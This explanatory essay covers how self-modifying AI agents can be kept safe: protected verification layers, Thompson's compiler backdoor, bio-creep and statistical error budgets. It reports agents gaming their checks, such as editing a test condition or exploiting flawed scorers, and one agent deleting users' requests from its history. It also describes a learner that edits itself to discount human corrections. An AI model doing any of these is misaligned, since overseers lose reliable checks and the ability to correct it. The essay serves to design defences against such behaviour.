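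The agent itself cannot infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is assertible, because that inference would produce a contradiction from the sentence "this sentence is not assertible". The agent also cannot assume that a given statement is either assertible or not. *Vingean Reflection* criticizes a related proposal of Weaver's, in which an agent acts on A, on "A is provable", on "it is provable that A is provable", and so on. The proposal works for the notebook but does not solve the original obstacle. It also does not let an agent rely on a copy of itself, because the agent cannot tell from watching the copy how many layers of "it is provable that" the copy's proof involved.

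*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that several of the standard logics philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief fail if the agent can form self-referring sentences. For example, the most common logic of knowledge has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows every statement, including the false ones.

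Ahrenbach proposes two logics that avoid this. He traces Löb's theorem to four ingredients: self-referring sentences, the ability to draw consequences from what one knows, automatic knowledge of every theorem of the logic, and positive introspection, meaning that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. Human-like agents can form self-referring sentences, and all the standard logics of this type include the next two ingredients, so positive introspection is the natural one to give up. People often fail at it anyway. But giving it up doesn't help the purchasing agent much, because its "knowledge" consists of proofs that a computer can check, and a formal system with ordinary arithmetic can always verify that it has proved what it has proved.

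A more radical way around the obstacle is to assume that the universe is finite. In *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, Hibbard notes that, according to current physics, the universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits of information. He proposes a logic for agents in such a universe that is both consistent and complete, so it settles every question that can arise in it. Gödel's and Löb's theorems do not apply because they need arithmetic with infinitely many numbers. An agent could in principle settle any question by checking every case. However, 10¹²⁰ bits have 2 to the power of 10¹²⁰ possible states, so a real agent would still need shortcuts and some reason to trust them.

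All of this assumes that agents decide what to do by proving theorems. In an abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares say that real-world agents are unlikely to rely entirely on formal proofs. But they argue that proofs are the best available model of reasoning about a smarter successor without predicting its every action, and that the usual alternative, maximizing expected utility, fails to capture this kind of reasoning.

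It is unclear how much of the obstacle remains for an agent that reasons with probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein write that many of the problems carry over to early probabilistic logics. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) are more hopeful. They build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that maximizes expected utility never strictly prefers an action that modifies it to the best action that doesn't.

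The assumptions are strong, as Demski and colleagues acknowledge. In their most realistic theorem, a self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and cannot force any further self-modification, so the theorem doesn't cover replacing the whole reasoner. The agent also has to know how valuable its best future choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this assumption and finds that if the agent's estimate of that value is off by at most ε, a self-modification can look better than the alternatives by at most ε. The agent stops favoring such changes altogether only if the error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

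### A theorem prover that extends itself

An agent can also avoid the obstacle by proving less about its successor. It can prove that the successor will do only what T would have permitted, without proving that everything T proves is true. This is the first line of the three-line argument above. The designers supply the second line themselves, once, when they decide to rely on T. The drawback is that no successor can ever adopt a stronger logic.

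Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis built for his 2009 dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin, works this way. It starts with a simple proof checker that accepts only tiny steps, which are easy for people to inspect but make proofs extremely long. Reordering a chain of statements joined by "or", for example, takes many steps. A user can write a new checker that accepts the whole reordering as one step, and then ask Milawa to adopt it.

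Before it switches, Milawa needs a proof of this statement about the new checker:

if the new checker accepts a proof of S, then the original checker would accept some proof of S.

The current checker has to verify that proof. If it accepts the proof, Milawa switches to the new checker and no longer has to write out the long proofs that the new one skips. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the statement is only that a longer proof exists, not that S is true.

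Davis repeated this until Milawa had eleven levels. Early levels added shortcuts for simple logical steps. Later ones could split a problem into cases and rewrite expressions into simpler forms, and the last added high-level methods such as induction. Each level made it practical to verify the next, since proving the most advanced checker correct in the tiny original steps would have taken far too long. The final checker accepts proofs in a very different style from the first, but every theorem it accepts is one the original could have accepted.

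Unlike the descending ladder, this method loses no logical strength, because all eleven levels share one logic. It also works for steps of any size, although Davis had a practical reason to keep them moderate. The preserved property is exact and concerns only programs and proofs, so Milawa needs no assumptions about suppliers or shipping. The purchasing agent could use the same method to upgrade its proof checker, but not to learn whether its beliefs about the world are correct.

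Milawa's guarantee still depends on the first checker and its logic being sound, which Milawa cannot prove. Davis and Magnus Myreen therefore used a separate system, HOL4, to prove that the logic is sound, that the core program of about 1,700 lines implements it correctly, and that the machine code running on the processor does too. HOL4 can prove Milawa's logic sound because its own logic is stronger. Proving HOL4's logic sound would require a still stronger one.

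## The case for a part the system may not change

Milawa could safely replace its proof checker because the current checker had to approve each replacement. If Milawa could have overwritten the checker without that approval, it could have installed one that accepts anything. Supporters of a fixed part therefore care less about the size of a change than about who controls the verification layer, meaning the tests, evaluators, data and acceptance rules that determine whether a system adopts a change.

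A tiny edit there can do more harm than a complete rewrite elsewhere. Suppose the purchasing agent's harness adopts new versions under this rule:

```python
if failed_tests == 0:
    adopt(new_version)
```

If the agent changes `==` to `>=`, every later version passes, no matter how many tests it fails.

If a system can edit the check on its own changes, passing that check is no longer evidence that a change is harmless. Suppose 90% of proposed changes are harmless and always pass, while harmful ones pass 5% of the time. Then about 99.4% of the changes that pass are harmless. If the system edits the check so that harmful changes always pass too, the figure drops to 90%, the same as for all proposed changes.

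Zhang and colleagues report in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that one version of their system earned a high score by altering what a check relied on instead of solving the problem. They saw such behavior more often when they did not hide the scoring functions from the agent.

### A limit outside the agent's reach

The company could take the $500 limit out of the purchasing agent's harness and put it in a separate program, which holds the only copy of the bank password:

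```python
def pay(order):
    with one_order_at_a_time:
        total = ledger.total_today() + order.amount
        if total > 500 and not person_approved(order):
            return "needs approval"
        ledger.add(order)
        bank.send(order)
```

The agent can call `pay` but cannot edit it, the ledger or the approval records. Two copies of the agent can no longer overspend by shopping at the same time, because the program handles one order at a time. A new tool for renewing subscriptions must also call `pay`, because nothing else can move money. The company doesn't have to work out whether the agent's latest version is a small edit or a complete rewrite.

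Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Exo*. Exo runs agents that edit their own harness mid-task, and it records everything they do. The proof uses the same kind of induction that supports small changes. It shows that the record stays intact after any number of edits, provided that every operation on it goes through a protected mechanism that only adds entries. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent chooses its edits.

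Exo also has a guardian, a program outside the agent's control that decides whether to install a new version. The induction extends to any property that the guardian requires of each version, but by default the guardian checks only that the new version builds. Krentsel and colleagues point out that acceptance shows only that a version passed the guardian's checks.

### Where recent systems draw the boundary

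Other designs from 2026 put the boundary in different places. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) keeps only a thin layer fixed and lets the agent edit the rest of its harness. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead lists the components that the agent may edit. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent with a protected core, which contains whatever would let the agent change its own grade.

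| Design | Outside the agent's control | Open to editing | What a new version must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krentsel and colleagues | History, passwords, guardian | Prompts, tools, use of memory, method of self-improvement | It builds |
| Xu | The interface that calls the model, runs commands and records the run; the acceptance check | Every file of the harness | A limit on new lines and a trial run with a stand-in model |
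| Luo and colleagues | An outside evaluator and anything not on the list | Listed prompts, memory and retrieval code; for some tasks, a local evaluator | Better validation results or, for the evaluator, closer agreement with the outside one |
| Ganesan | Scorers, hidden test data, budget, acceptance rules | Prompts, tools, written lessons, method of proposing changes | No clear drop on two sets of tasks, and at most 1.5 times the cost |

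A system with a fixed part can still improve itself. On AppWorld, a test built around everyday apps, Exo's self-editing agent cost 61% less per unfamiliar task than the same agent without self-editing, and each passed 96.9% of the tasks.

But protecting the checks is not enough if they test very little. Xu objects to lists of editable components because they leave no room for mechanisms that nobody thought of in advance. Xu's agent starts with a 49-line harness and may change any part of it. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, the resulting harnesses scored about 5 percentage points higher than the original on unfamiliar tasks. With the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna, the harness scored 9 points lower. Luna had added code that deleted old messages, sometimes including the user's requests, when a conversation grew long. Tasks then took longer. Luna wrongly attributed this to useless repetition and cut the history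 it kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000.

Each of these versions passed, because Xu's system never compared a new version's scores with the old version's. The safeguards outside the harness stayed in place, but they didn't test whether the agent retained what people had asked for. A purchasing agent whose spending limit appeared only in an early message could lose that limit in the same way.

Luo and colleagues apply different rules to different kinds of edits. The agent can freely try changes to its prompts and memory, and the system keeps those that improve its results. The agent can change the local evaluator, which scores its everyday attempts, only after that evaluator has disagreed with an outside one that the agent cannot edit. The system accepts the change only if it resolves more of the recorded disagreements without breaking cases that already worked.

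One task was to pack circles into a square. The local evaluator initially did not check whether the circles overlapped or stuck out of the square, so an invalid arrangement scored 35.5 locally and 0 in the outside evaluation. The agent added the missing checks but allowed overlaps of up to 10⁻⁸, when the task allowed only 10⁻¹². It corrected this after a later arrangement exposed the mistake. Its final score, about 2.636, matched the best result from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system. If the agent had been unable to change any part of the local evaluator, the evaluator would have kept giving high scores to impossible arrangements.

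The part a system may not change is easiest to define when a small program can check whether an answer is correct. In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), agents rewrite their methods for proving theorems, but only the proof-checking language Lean determines whether a proof is valid. No comparable program can check whether an agent has served a company well.

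### A fault that survives every rewrite

Even a protected check depends on the tools that build and run it. One such tool is the compiler, which translates the source code people read into the binary code a machine runs. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) how a compiler can carry behavior that appears nowhere in its source code. Programmers wrote the C compiler in C, so each version compiles the next.

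Thompson began with a harmless example. In C, `\v` stands for the vertical tab character. When programmers first add it to the compiler, they have to specify that it is character number 11. Once they have compiled that version, they can change the source to say, in effect, that `\v` means `\v`. The number 11 is no longer in the source, but the binary still contains it and passes it on to every later version.

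The same thing can happen with a harmful change. Thompson changed the compiler to add a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. A second change made the compiler recognize its own source and insert both changes into the new binary. Thompson could then delete both from the source. Anyone who recompiled the clean source with the altered compiler would get another altered compiler, and reading the source would not reveal the problem.

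Thompson really did this, according to a page of notes called *Trusting Trust*. A colleague noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, and accidentally removed the hidden changes when rebuilding it from assembly code.

Rewriting from a specification can remove a fault from the old code but not from the agent that writes the new code, which weakens the case for this approach. Thompson's compiler looked for particular patterns, so a sufficiently different login program might have escaped it. A language model can recognize what a program is for, so a fault in an agent could survive a much more thorough redesign. Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that contamination in self-modifying coding agents often persisted through later rounds on clean tasks.

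David A. Wheeler developed a remedy called diverse double-compiling in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. Suppose an engineer has a suspect compiler, its source code, and a second compiler from an unrelated project.

1. The engineer compiles the suspect's source with the second compiler. The resulting binary will look different from the suspect, because the two compilers translate code differently, but it should behave as the source says.
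2. The engineer uses that new binary to compile the same source again.
3. The engineer compares the result with the suspect, byte for byte.

If the suspect compiler was built from its own source without hidden changes, the two files are identical. If it contains Thompson's changes, the files differ, because the second compiler never inserted them. The method works only if compiling the same source twice gives the same bytes. The second compiler must translate the source correctly and must not carry the same hidden changes, but it can be slow or otherwise impractical for everyday use. This requirement is much weaker than independent failure, which Knight and Leveson looked for and did not find. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to its source, so people still have to read the source.

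A company can use Wheeler's method on the compiler that builds its verification layer, but not on an agent's rewrites, because two agents given the same specification will write different code. The company could have a second agent write the same component and then test whether the two versions behave the same way, but this will miss a hidden behavior unless some test triggers it. The two agents' models may also have learned the same fault from overlapping training data.

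### When edits enlarge what a system can learn

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to limit edits. Suppose the purchasing agent learns from a manager's past decisions which orders need approval. It might start with rules of the form "ask if the amount is above a threshold" and then extend itself to rules like "ask if a certain polynomial in the amount is positive". A polynomial of degree *d* can match any pattern of answers on *d* + 1 different amounts. With 50 past orders of different sizes, a polynomial of degree 49 can therefore match every decision, even if the manager flipped a coin each time. Such a match is no evidence that the rule will predict the manager's decision on the next order.

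The capacity of a family of rules, or its VC dimension, is the largest number of cases on which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. It is 1 for the threshold rules and *d* + 1 for the polynomials. The standard guarantee for learning from examples is that, given enough examples, the learner will probably choose a rule nearly as good as the best in the family, whatever kinds of cases it meets. Wang and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds for a system that edits itself if and only if the family of all rules it could reach through edits it would accept has finite capacity.

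The proof applies two standard results to the combined family. If the family has capacity *K*, then with *m* examples the gap between a rule's measured and true error is at most roughly √(*K*/*m*) for every rule at once, so more examples make the measurement reliable. If the capacity is unlimited, then for any *m* there are 2*m* cases on which the family can produce every pattern. A learner that has seen *m* examples has no information about at least half of those cases. Averaged over all patterns, it gets half of the unseen cases wrong, so for some pattern its expected error is at least a quarter. Since this holds for every *m*, no number of examples is enough.

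Limiting the capacity of each version separately isn't enough to preserve the guarantee. A version that contains one fixed list of answers has capacity zero, but all the possible lists together have unlimited capacity. An agent can therefore lose the guarantee through a series of edits that each looked like an improvement, given the evidence it had.

Wang and colleagues propose accepting an edit only if it passes two gates. The new rules must belong to a family of limited capacity that people fixed in advance, and the error on separate validation data must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most by which measured and true error are likely to differ for any rule in the family, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. Measurement error can account for at most 2ε of the drop, ε for each version, so the true error must have fallen by at least τ.

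If ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, the measured error has to fall by 5 points. If the first version is wrong 20% of the time and the best rule in the family is wrong 5% of the time, the system can accept at most 15 edits. The bound covers the whole family at once, so it does not weaken as the system tries more edits.

All of this depends on the gates staying in place. A system rewarded for short-term gains has a reason to loosen them, so Wang and colleagues say that designers must either make the gates unchangeable or require every change to them to preserve the same cap. They do not claim to have solved the problem of how to protect the mechanism that enforces these rules.

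The theorem assumes that examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, that the validation data are separate from the training data, and that the system makes one kind of edit at a time unless someone caps the combined result. A purchasing agent breaks the first assumption because prices change and the agent's own choices affect which orders the manager sees. Sengupta (2026) notes in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* that self-evolving agents generally violate such assumptions because they help produce the data and the evaluator used to judge them.

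A finite cap on capacity can also be too loose to help. A harness of 400 lines with 40 characters each takes up 128,000 bits, so there are at most 2^128,000 such programs. If the model's weights stay fixed and its output doesn't vary, the capacity of this set of programs is at most 128,000. That meets the theorem's condition, but a useful guarantee would need far more than 128,000 examples, and most test suites for agents have a few hundred tasks. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that large neural networks often learn well without any such guarantee. The result supports fixing the acceptance rule and limiting what edits can reach. However, it concerns average error, so an agent could pass both gates and still lose its spending limit.

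### Keeping a fixed part correct

A system can't correct mistakes in a part it may not change. Two of the scoring programs in Ganesan's protected core had flaws that agents exploited for a full round before Ganesan fixed them. In another run, an agent wrote the scoring program at the start, and the protected core and a second agent checked it. The program ranked solutions in the wrong order, and none of the checks caught the error. Even a correct check can go out of date. Wei and colleagues call for repeated validation of self-evolving harnesses because both the tasks and the evaluators drift over time.

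The usual reply is to let people change the fixed part through a slower process. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that an agent could propose new tests as it discovers failures, while someone independent authorizes any change to the acceptance criteria. In *Ouroboros* (2026), a coding agent that develops itself, several models review the lines changed in each self-modification. Changing the limits of that review requires a separate review of the plan. The agent cannot delete its core principles, and its operator must always be able to stop it at once.

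Before any change to the purchasing agent's `pay` takes effect, the company might require approval from two people and a replay of a year of orders. It could let the agent add tests freely, since an extra test can only make acceptance stricter, but require approval to remove or change one. The company needs a way to approve such changes because tests sometimes have to change for good reasons, as some did in the Bun port.

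A slow process is practical only if the fixed part is small enough for people to understand and rarely needs to change. The `pay` function is a few lines long. Exo's core has about 20,000 lines, while the harness that the agent starts with and may edit has about 1,000. Krentsel and colleagues call the protected layer minimal because it performs few functions, but it is still large enough to contain mistakes.

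A redesign can also change what the fixed part connects to. Suppose a new version of the agent starts buying from French suppliers and sends `pay` an amount of 480, meaning euros. The function, which nobody has edited, treats it as $480 and approves a purchase that may cost more than $500. The company can reduce this risk by placing the limit as close as possible to the payment itself, for example by having the bank enforce it in dollars. Wei and colleagues also recommend keeping abilities separate from permissions, so that an agent that writes a new payment tool does not automatically gain the right to spend. They regard checking how components behave in combination as an unsolved problem.

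A fixed part protects only what it can detect, and this is the hardest limitation to remove. The `pay` function detects money leaving the account, but not the agent accepting 30 days' credit from a supplier or misleading the person who approves an order. Tests have the same weakness. In Xu's experiment, one late edit made a certain kind of task impossible, and the score on the benchmark containing it fell from 47 to 38. The agent had rerun 20 old tasks to guard against such losses, but none was of that kind.

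Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), who also proved the capacity result, take this objection further in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They argue that a system can pass every test of its present behavior while becoming harder to correct. They describe a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually edits itself to give the corrections less weight. It keeps getting better at its task, so nothing looks wrong until someone needs to change what it does. They propose testing how strongly each new version responds to a batch of corrections. Before adopting a successor, the company could lower the limit to $300 in a trial, without changing `pay`, and see whether the agent starts asking sooner.

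## Whether small losses add up over many changes

A learner can stop responding to corrections so slowly that no one notices the loss at any one step. Rules that permit a small loss at each step allow this kind of decline. If each version may score up to one percentage point below the previous one (a non-inferiority margin), the purchasing agent's test score could fall from 90% to 60% over 30 permitted changes. The score might also hold steady or rise, because some changes help. The outcome depends on which changes the agent proposes and which earlier version each proposal is compared with.

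### Bio-creep

Drug researchers met this problem before programmers did. Regulators may approve a new drug because a trial shows that it is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each later trial compares its drug with the most recently approved one, the approved drugs can become steadily less effective, which researchers call bio-creep.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for medical programs that learn from data. Their program decides whether a patient has a disease. They score it on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version is acceptable if it is no more than 0.05 worse on either measure and better on at least one.

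In one simulation, each proposed version was 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the two measures swapped roles every time. If the program started at 0.80 on both and its developers adopted every proposal, the true scores would be:

| Changes adopted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8000 | 0.8000 |
| 1 | 0.7750 | 0.8125 |
| 2 | 0.7875 | 0.7875 |
| 3 | 0.7625 | 0.8000 |
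| 4 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 |
| 20 | 0.6750 | 0.6750 |

Every version in this series is acceptable when compared with the one before it. After two changes the program is already worse than the original on both measures, and after 20 it has lost 0.125 on both, two and a half times the margin. Developers can cause this decline without intending to. Feng and colleagues mention developers who make a program cheaper by having it use fewer measurements, and developers who repeatedly fit it too closely to their training data.

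The approval rules in the simulation were based on tests of each proposal on data from new patients, not on the true scores. This slowed the decline but did not stop it. When each proposal only had to be acceptable compared with the last approved version, the program went through about nine changes in 200 rounds, and its sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715.

Feng and colleagues compared this rule with two others in several simulations. The table gives specificity, and sensitivity was nearly the same.

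| A new version must be acceptable against | Final score when proposals steadily got worse (start 0.79) | Final score when proposals got better and worse by turns (start 0.70) | Average score when every proposal was much better (start 0.68) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| The first version | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Every approved version | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

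Comparing proposals with the first version stopped the steady decline but did worst when proposals alternated between getting better and getting worse. In that simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The original program was weak, so almost any proposal beat it. Once the program had reached about 0.80, a proposal that scored 0.75 was a clear step backward but still looked good compared with the original's 0.70. Under this rule, the program took on about 42 changes in 100 rounds, and its average score was barely higher than if the developers had approved every proposal.

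The same could happen to the purchasing agent. If version 0 always asked for approval, comparing each new version with it would protect that behavior. But if engineers taught version 50 to recognize fake invoices, a later version could lose that ability and still pass, because it would be no worse at the task than version 0.

Comparing each new version with every approved version prevents both problems. Apart from testing errors, no new version can fall more than 0.05 below the best score that any approved version has reached on either measure. The extra comparisons don't increase the risk of a wrong approval if they run in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. To be wrongly approved, a bad proposal must pass the test against the first version for which it is truly unacceptable, and that test is run only once.

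This rule was the slowest to adopt large improvements, partly because it also used stricter tests than the other two, with a total error allowance of 0.2 shared among the tests in any window of 15 rounds. It also failed when conditions changed. In another simulation, each proposal was worse than the current version on average, but the two did well at different times. The rule approved some proposals while they were doing well, and specificity ended at 0.63, compared with 0.77 for the original program left unchanged. A company would run the same risk if it tested a new purchasing agent only during the December sales.

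Feng and colleagues conclude that an automatic rule cannot control errors forever without giving up much of the benefit of good changes. They suggest that experts could examine the whole program every couple of years and let automatic rules handle the updates in between. This would combine small checked changes with the occasional thorough review that supporters of rewriting want, without requiring a rewrite.

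In *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, also tells manufacturers to compare each modified device with the one in their most recent 510(k) rather than with the last version. A 510(k) is the application through which FDA clears many devices for sale. Manufacturers can make a number of changes without applying again, but they should submit a new application once the cumulative effect could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The reference version therefore stays the same while small changes accumulate, and it changes only after FDA has reviewed a new one. Devices could still drift over a series of clearances, but there are far fewer clearances than changes.

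The guidance also warns that software failures tend to be systematic, so traditional statistics cannot establish how probable they are. If nobody can estimate the probability of harm, manufacturers should judge a risk by its severity alone. This caution is useful for agents too, because an average test score gives a rare failure that empties a bank account no more weight than a minor one.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer of an AI-enabled device describe future modifications, how it will validate them, and what effects it expects. If FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application for each. Feng and colleagues were responding to an early proposal for such plans. Their simulations show that if a plan compared each update only with the last, performance could decline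 over a long series of updates that FDA had authorized in advance.

### A budget for mistakes

Even when compared with the right reference version, a new version can do well on a sample of tasks by luck. If the company tests 100 useless changes, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. An error budget limits this chance by setting a fixed total probability of wrongly accepting a change and dividing it among all the changes the system ever tests.

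Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with statistical tests that share such a budget. Let α₁ be the level of the first test, meaning the highest chance that it accepts a change that is not an improvement, and let α₂, α₃ and so on be the levels of later tests. Their theorem is that if

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ,

then the probability of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement is at most δ. The proof uses the fact that the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their chances. This holds even if the events depend on one another, so the agent may use the results of earlier tests to choose what to propose next.

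To make the budget last forever, the levels have to shrink. Wu and colleagues give test number k the level

αₖ = 0.05 / (k(k + 1)).

The first test has a level of 0.025, the second about 0.0083, the tenth about 0.00045 and the hundredth about 0.000005. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), most terms cancel in the sum, and the first K levels add up to 0.05 × (1 − 1/(K + 1)), which is always less than 0.05.

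In the argument about a billion modifications, Yudkowsky asked what would make the chance of failure shrink from one change to the next. Under this rule, it shrinks because the rule requires stronger evidence at each successive test. But the theorem concerns only whether a change raises the expected score on a chosen set of tasks, and a failure to do so is much less serious than corrupted goals.

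The guarantee also requires the agent to settle on a proposal before anyone draws the data for its final test. Every test must count against the budget, even if it rejects the change or crashes halfway. If restarting the system resets the count to one, the system gets a new budget and the total risk is no longer limited to 5%. Wu and colleagues therefore put the count, the test data and the acceptance rule in a protected verification layer.

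### What the budget prevents and what it costs

Wu and colleagues tried the rule on a program that estimates integrals (areas under curves). The program splits each curve into between 8 and 64 intervals, and each proposed change alters that number. The score is the share of 36 integrals that the program estimates accurately enough. The researchers had computed every answer beforehand, so they knew which changes really helped. They ran 2,000 series of 40 proposals each.

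With screening alone, the program adopted a change if it did better on eight randomly drawn integrals. In 76.5% of the series it adopted at least one change that was not an improvement, and each of those series included a harmful change. The full rule also required a change to pass a larger test within the error budget. Under this rule, Wu and colleagues observed no wrong adoptions, and the average final score rose from 75.8% to 77.7%. The full rule needed about 8.9 times as many evaluations.

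The larger test, not the budget, prevented wrong adoptions here. A version of the rule that gave every test the same 5% level also made none and used slightly fewer evaluations. When the researchers required more accurate estimates, even the eight-integral screening made no mistakes, and the full rule used three times as many evaluations as the screening to reach the same final score.

The budget itself made a difference in a second set of simulations, but the results were discouraging. In one setting, where the best available changes brought a gain of 0.10, giving every test a 5% level led to a wrong adoption in 3.95% of the series. The budget cut this to 0.15%, but almost all the wrong adoptions it prevented were of changes that had no effect, and only one series in 2,000 had included a harmful change. The budget also reduced the average number of useful changes per series from 1.30 to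 0.32 and the total gain by about three-quarters.

Each useless change is another chance to break something that the score doesn't measure. Still, three-quarters of the progress is a lot to give up to avoid changes that mostly did nothing.

The progress disappears because later tests have little power, meaning little chance of accepting a real improvement. Suppose a change has a true gain of 0.10 and the test can use up to 512 observations. At a level of 0.05, Wu and colleagues' test accepts the change 28.7% of the time. At the level of the tenth test, it accepts the same change only 4.6% of the time. A better test would help, but Wu and colleagues calculated that no test could accept the change more than 14.6% of the time at that level with up to 512 observations.

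They also proved that some systems of this kind must eventually stop changing. If the levels add up to a finite total, and the evidence in any one test can favor a change only up to a fixed strength, the system will accept only finitely many changes, however many good ones it proposes. Limited evidence restricts how many times likelier a good change is to pass than a useless one, so as the chance for useless changes shrinks toward zero, the chance for good ones does too. The theorem gives no practical estimate of when this happens. For tests with 512 observations, its bound on the expected number of accepted changes is larger than the number of atoms in the universe. A system can also avoid this limit by collecting more evidence at each test.

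In a trial on a real neural network, a large gain was much easier to confirm than a small one. The network classified photographs, and each proposal was a further round of training with a different learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The researchers compared each proposed network with its predecessor on 25,000 random draws from a pool of test photographs. For the first proposal, only the new network was right in 3,941 draws and only the old one in 954, so the system adopted it. The second proposal had looked 0.4 percentage points better during development, but on the new draws the counts were 401 and 405, and the system rejected it. The difference was too small for 25,000 draws to show whether the second change was slightly good or slightly bad.

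### The price of splitting a gain into small steps

Wu and colleagues give a formula for how much evidence is enough. Suppose a change raises the average score by μ, on tasks scored from 0 to 1. A simple test with level α will accept the change with probability at least 1 − β if the number of tasks on which it compares the two versions is more than

(2 / μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

The number of comparisons needed to confirm a gain μ is proportional to 1/μ², so halving the gain quadruples the number needed. If the agent splits one gain into n equal steps, testing each step takes n² times as many comparisons as testing the single change. Testing all n steps therefore takes about n³ times as many comparisons as testing the single change.

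For example, suppose a change to the purchasing agent raises its average score by 0.10, and the company accepts a 20% chance of missing a real gain. Testing the change at the first level of the budget then takes about 2,030 comparisons. If the agent makes the same improvement in ten steps of 0.01, the first step alone takes about 203,000. The later steps take more because their levels are stricter, and the whole series takes about 2.8 million, which is about 1,400 times as many as the single change and somewhat more than 10³.

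This formula tends to overestimate the evidence needed to test small changes, because it allows for two versions getting very different results on every task, whereas a small edit usually affects few tasks. Suppose a single large change fixes 15 tasks in every 100 and breaks 5. Each of ten small steps might then fix 1.5 and break 0.5. The ratio of fixes to breaks is three to one in both cases, so a test that looks only at tasks where the versions disagree needs about the same number of disagreements. But finding that many takes ten times as many tasks for a small step. Testing all ten steps therefore takes about 100 times as much evidence as testing the single large change, or n² times as much instead of n³.

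If the company can work out in advance which tasks a step will affect and run only those, the amount of testing falls to about n times. A reviewer who reads the code and sees that an edit affects only orders in foreign currencies doesn't need thousands of ordinary orders to test it. If a proof shows that an edit changes nothing, the company needs no statistical evidence.

A company can also reduce the evidence it needs, without a rewrite, by testing ten small edits together. But a harmful edit can pass when it is tested with nine good ones. If the batch fails, engineers have to find out which edit caused the failure.

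The calculation is different when the aim is to avoid losses. Suppose the company will tolerate a total loss of 0.05 over ten changes. It could compare each version with the one before and allow a loss of 0.005 per change, or compare every version with the original and allow a loss of 0.05 each time. If the changes don't actually affect the score, the second method needs about a hundredth of the evidence per test, because the loss it has to rule out is ten times as large. Comparing with an old version therefore needs less evidence and protects better against small losses adding up, as long as the company also compares with the better versions that came later.

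### Protecting the tasks that already work

A system might try to protect old behavior more directly by separating the tasks it already handles from those it fails. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* proposes such a rule, called Two-Gate validation. It is unrelated to the two gates that Wang, Dorchen and Jin designed to limit what a system can learn.

The rule needs the current agent's failure rate, Z, and two measurements of the proposed version. L is how much the overall score rises because of tasks on which the current agent fails. D is the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks on which the current agent succeeds. The system accepts the new version only if L is at least some threshold τ and D is at most some threshold δ. It also requires that

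τ > (1 − Z) × δ,

with extra room for measurement error in every quantity. The right-hand side is the overall loss if every permitted change on the successful tasks turns out to be for the worse.

Suppose the purchasing agent fails 30% of its tasks and δ is 0.05. The worst permitted loss is then 0.7 × 0.05, or 3.5 percentage points. If the new version gains six points from tasks that used to fail, its overall score must rise by at least 2.5 points, ignoring measurement error. These guaranteed gains add up over a series of changes. If the chances of error at each step also stay within a small total, the final agent will very probably beat the first by at least the sum of the guaranteed gains.

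With δ at 0.05 and perfect measurements, the rule can accept no new version once the agent's score passes about 95%. Measurement error lowers this limit. Suppose the agent fails only 4% of its tasks. Fixing all of them would raise its score by four points, but the rule has to allow for a loss of 0.96 × 0.05, or 4.8 points. It would therefore reject a version that fixed every remaining failure and broke nothing.

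The theory's alternative, the Measured-margin rule, subtracts the losses that a new version seems to have caused, plus an allowance for error, instead of the largest loss that the rule permits. A version that causes no losses can then pass even when the agent is nearly perfect. But the remaining gains shrink, and in the worst case the minimum number of evaluations needed to confirm them provably grows without limit. It at least doubles each time the distance to a perfect score halves, whatever method the tester uses.

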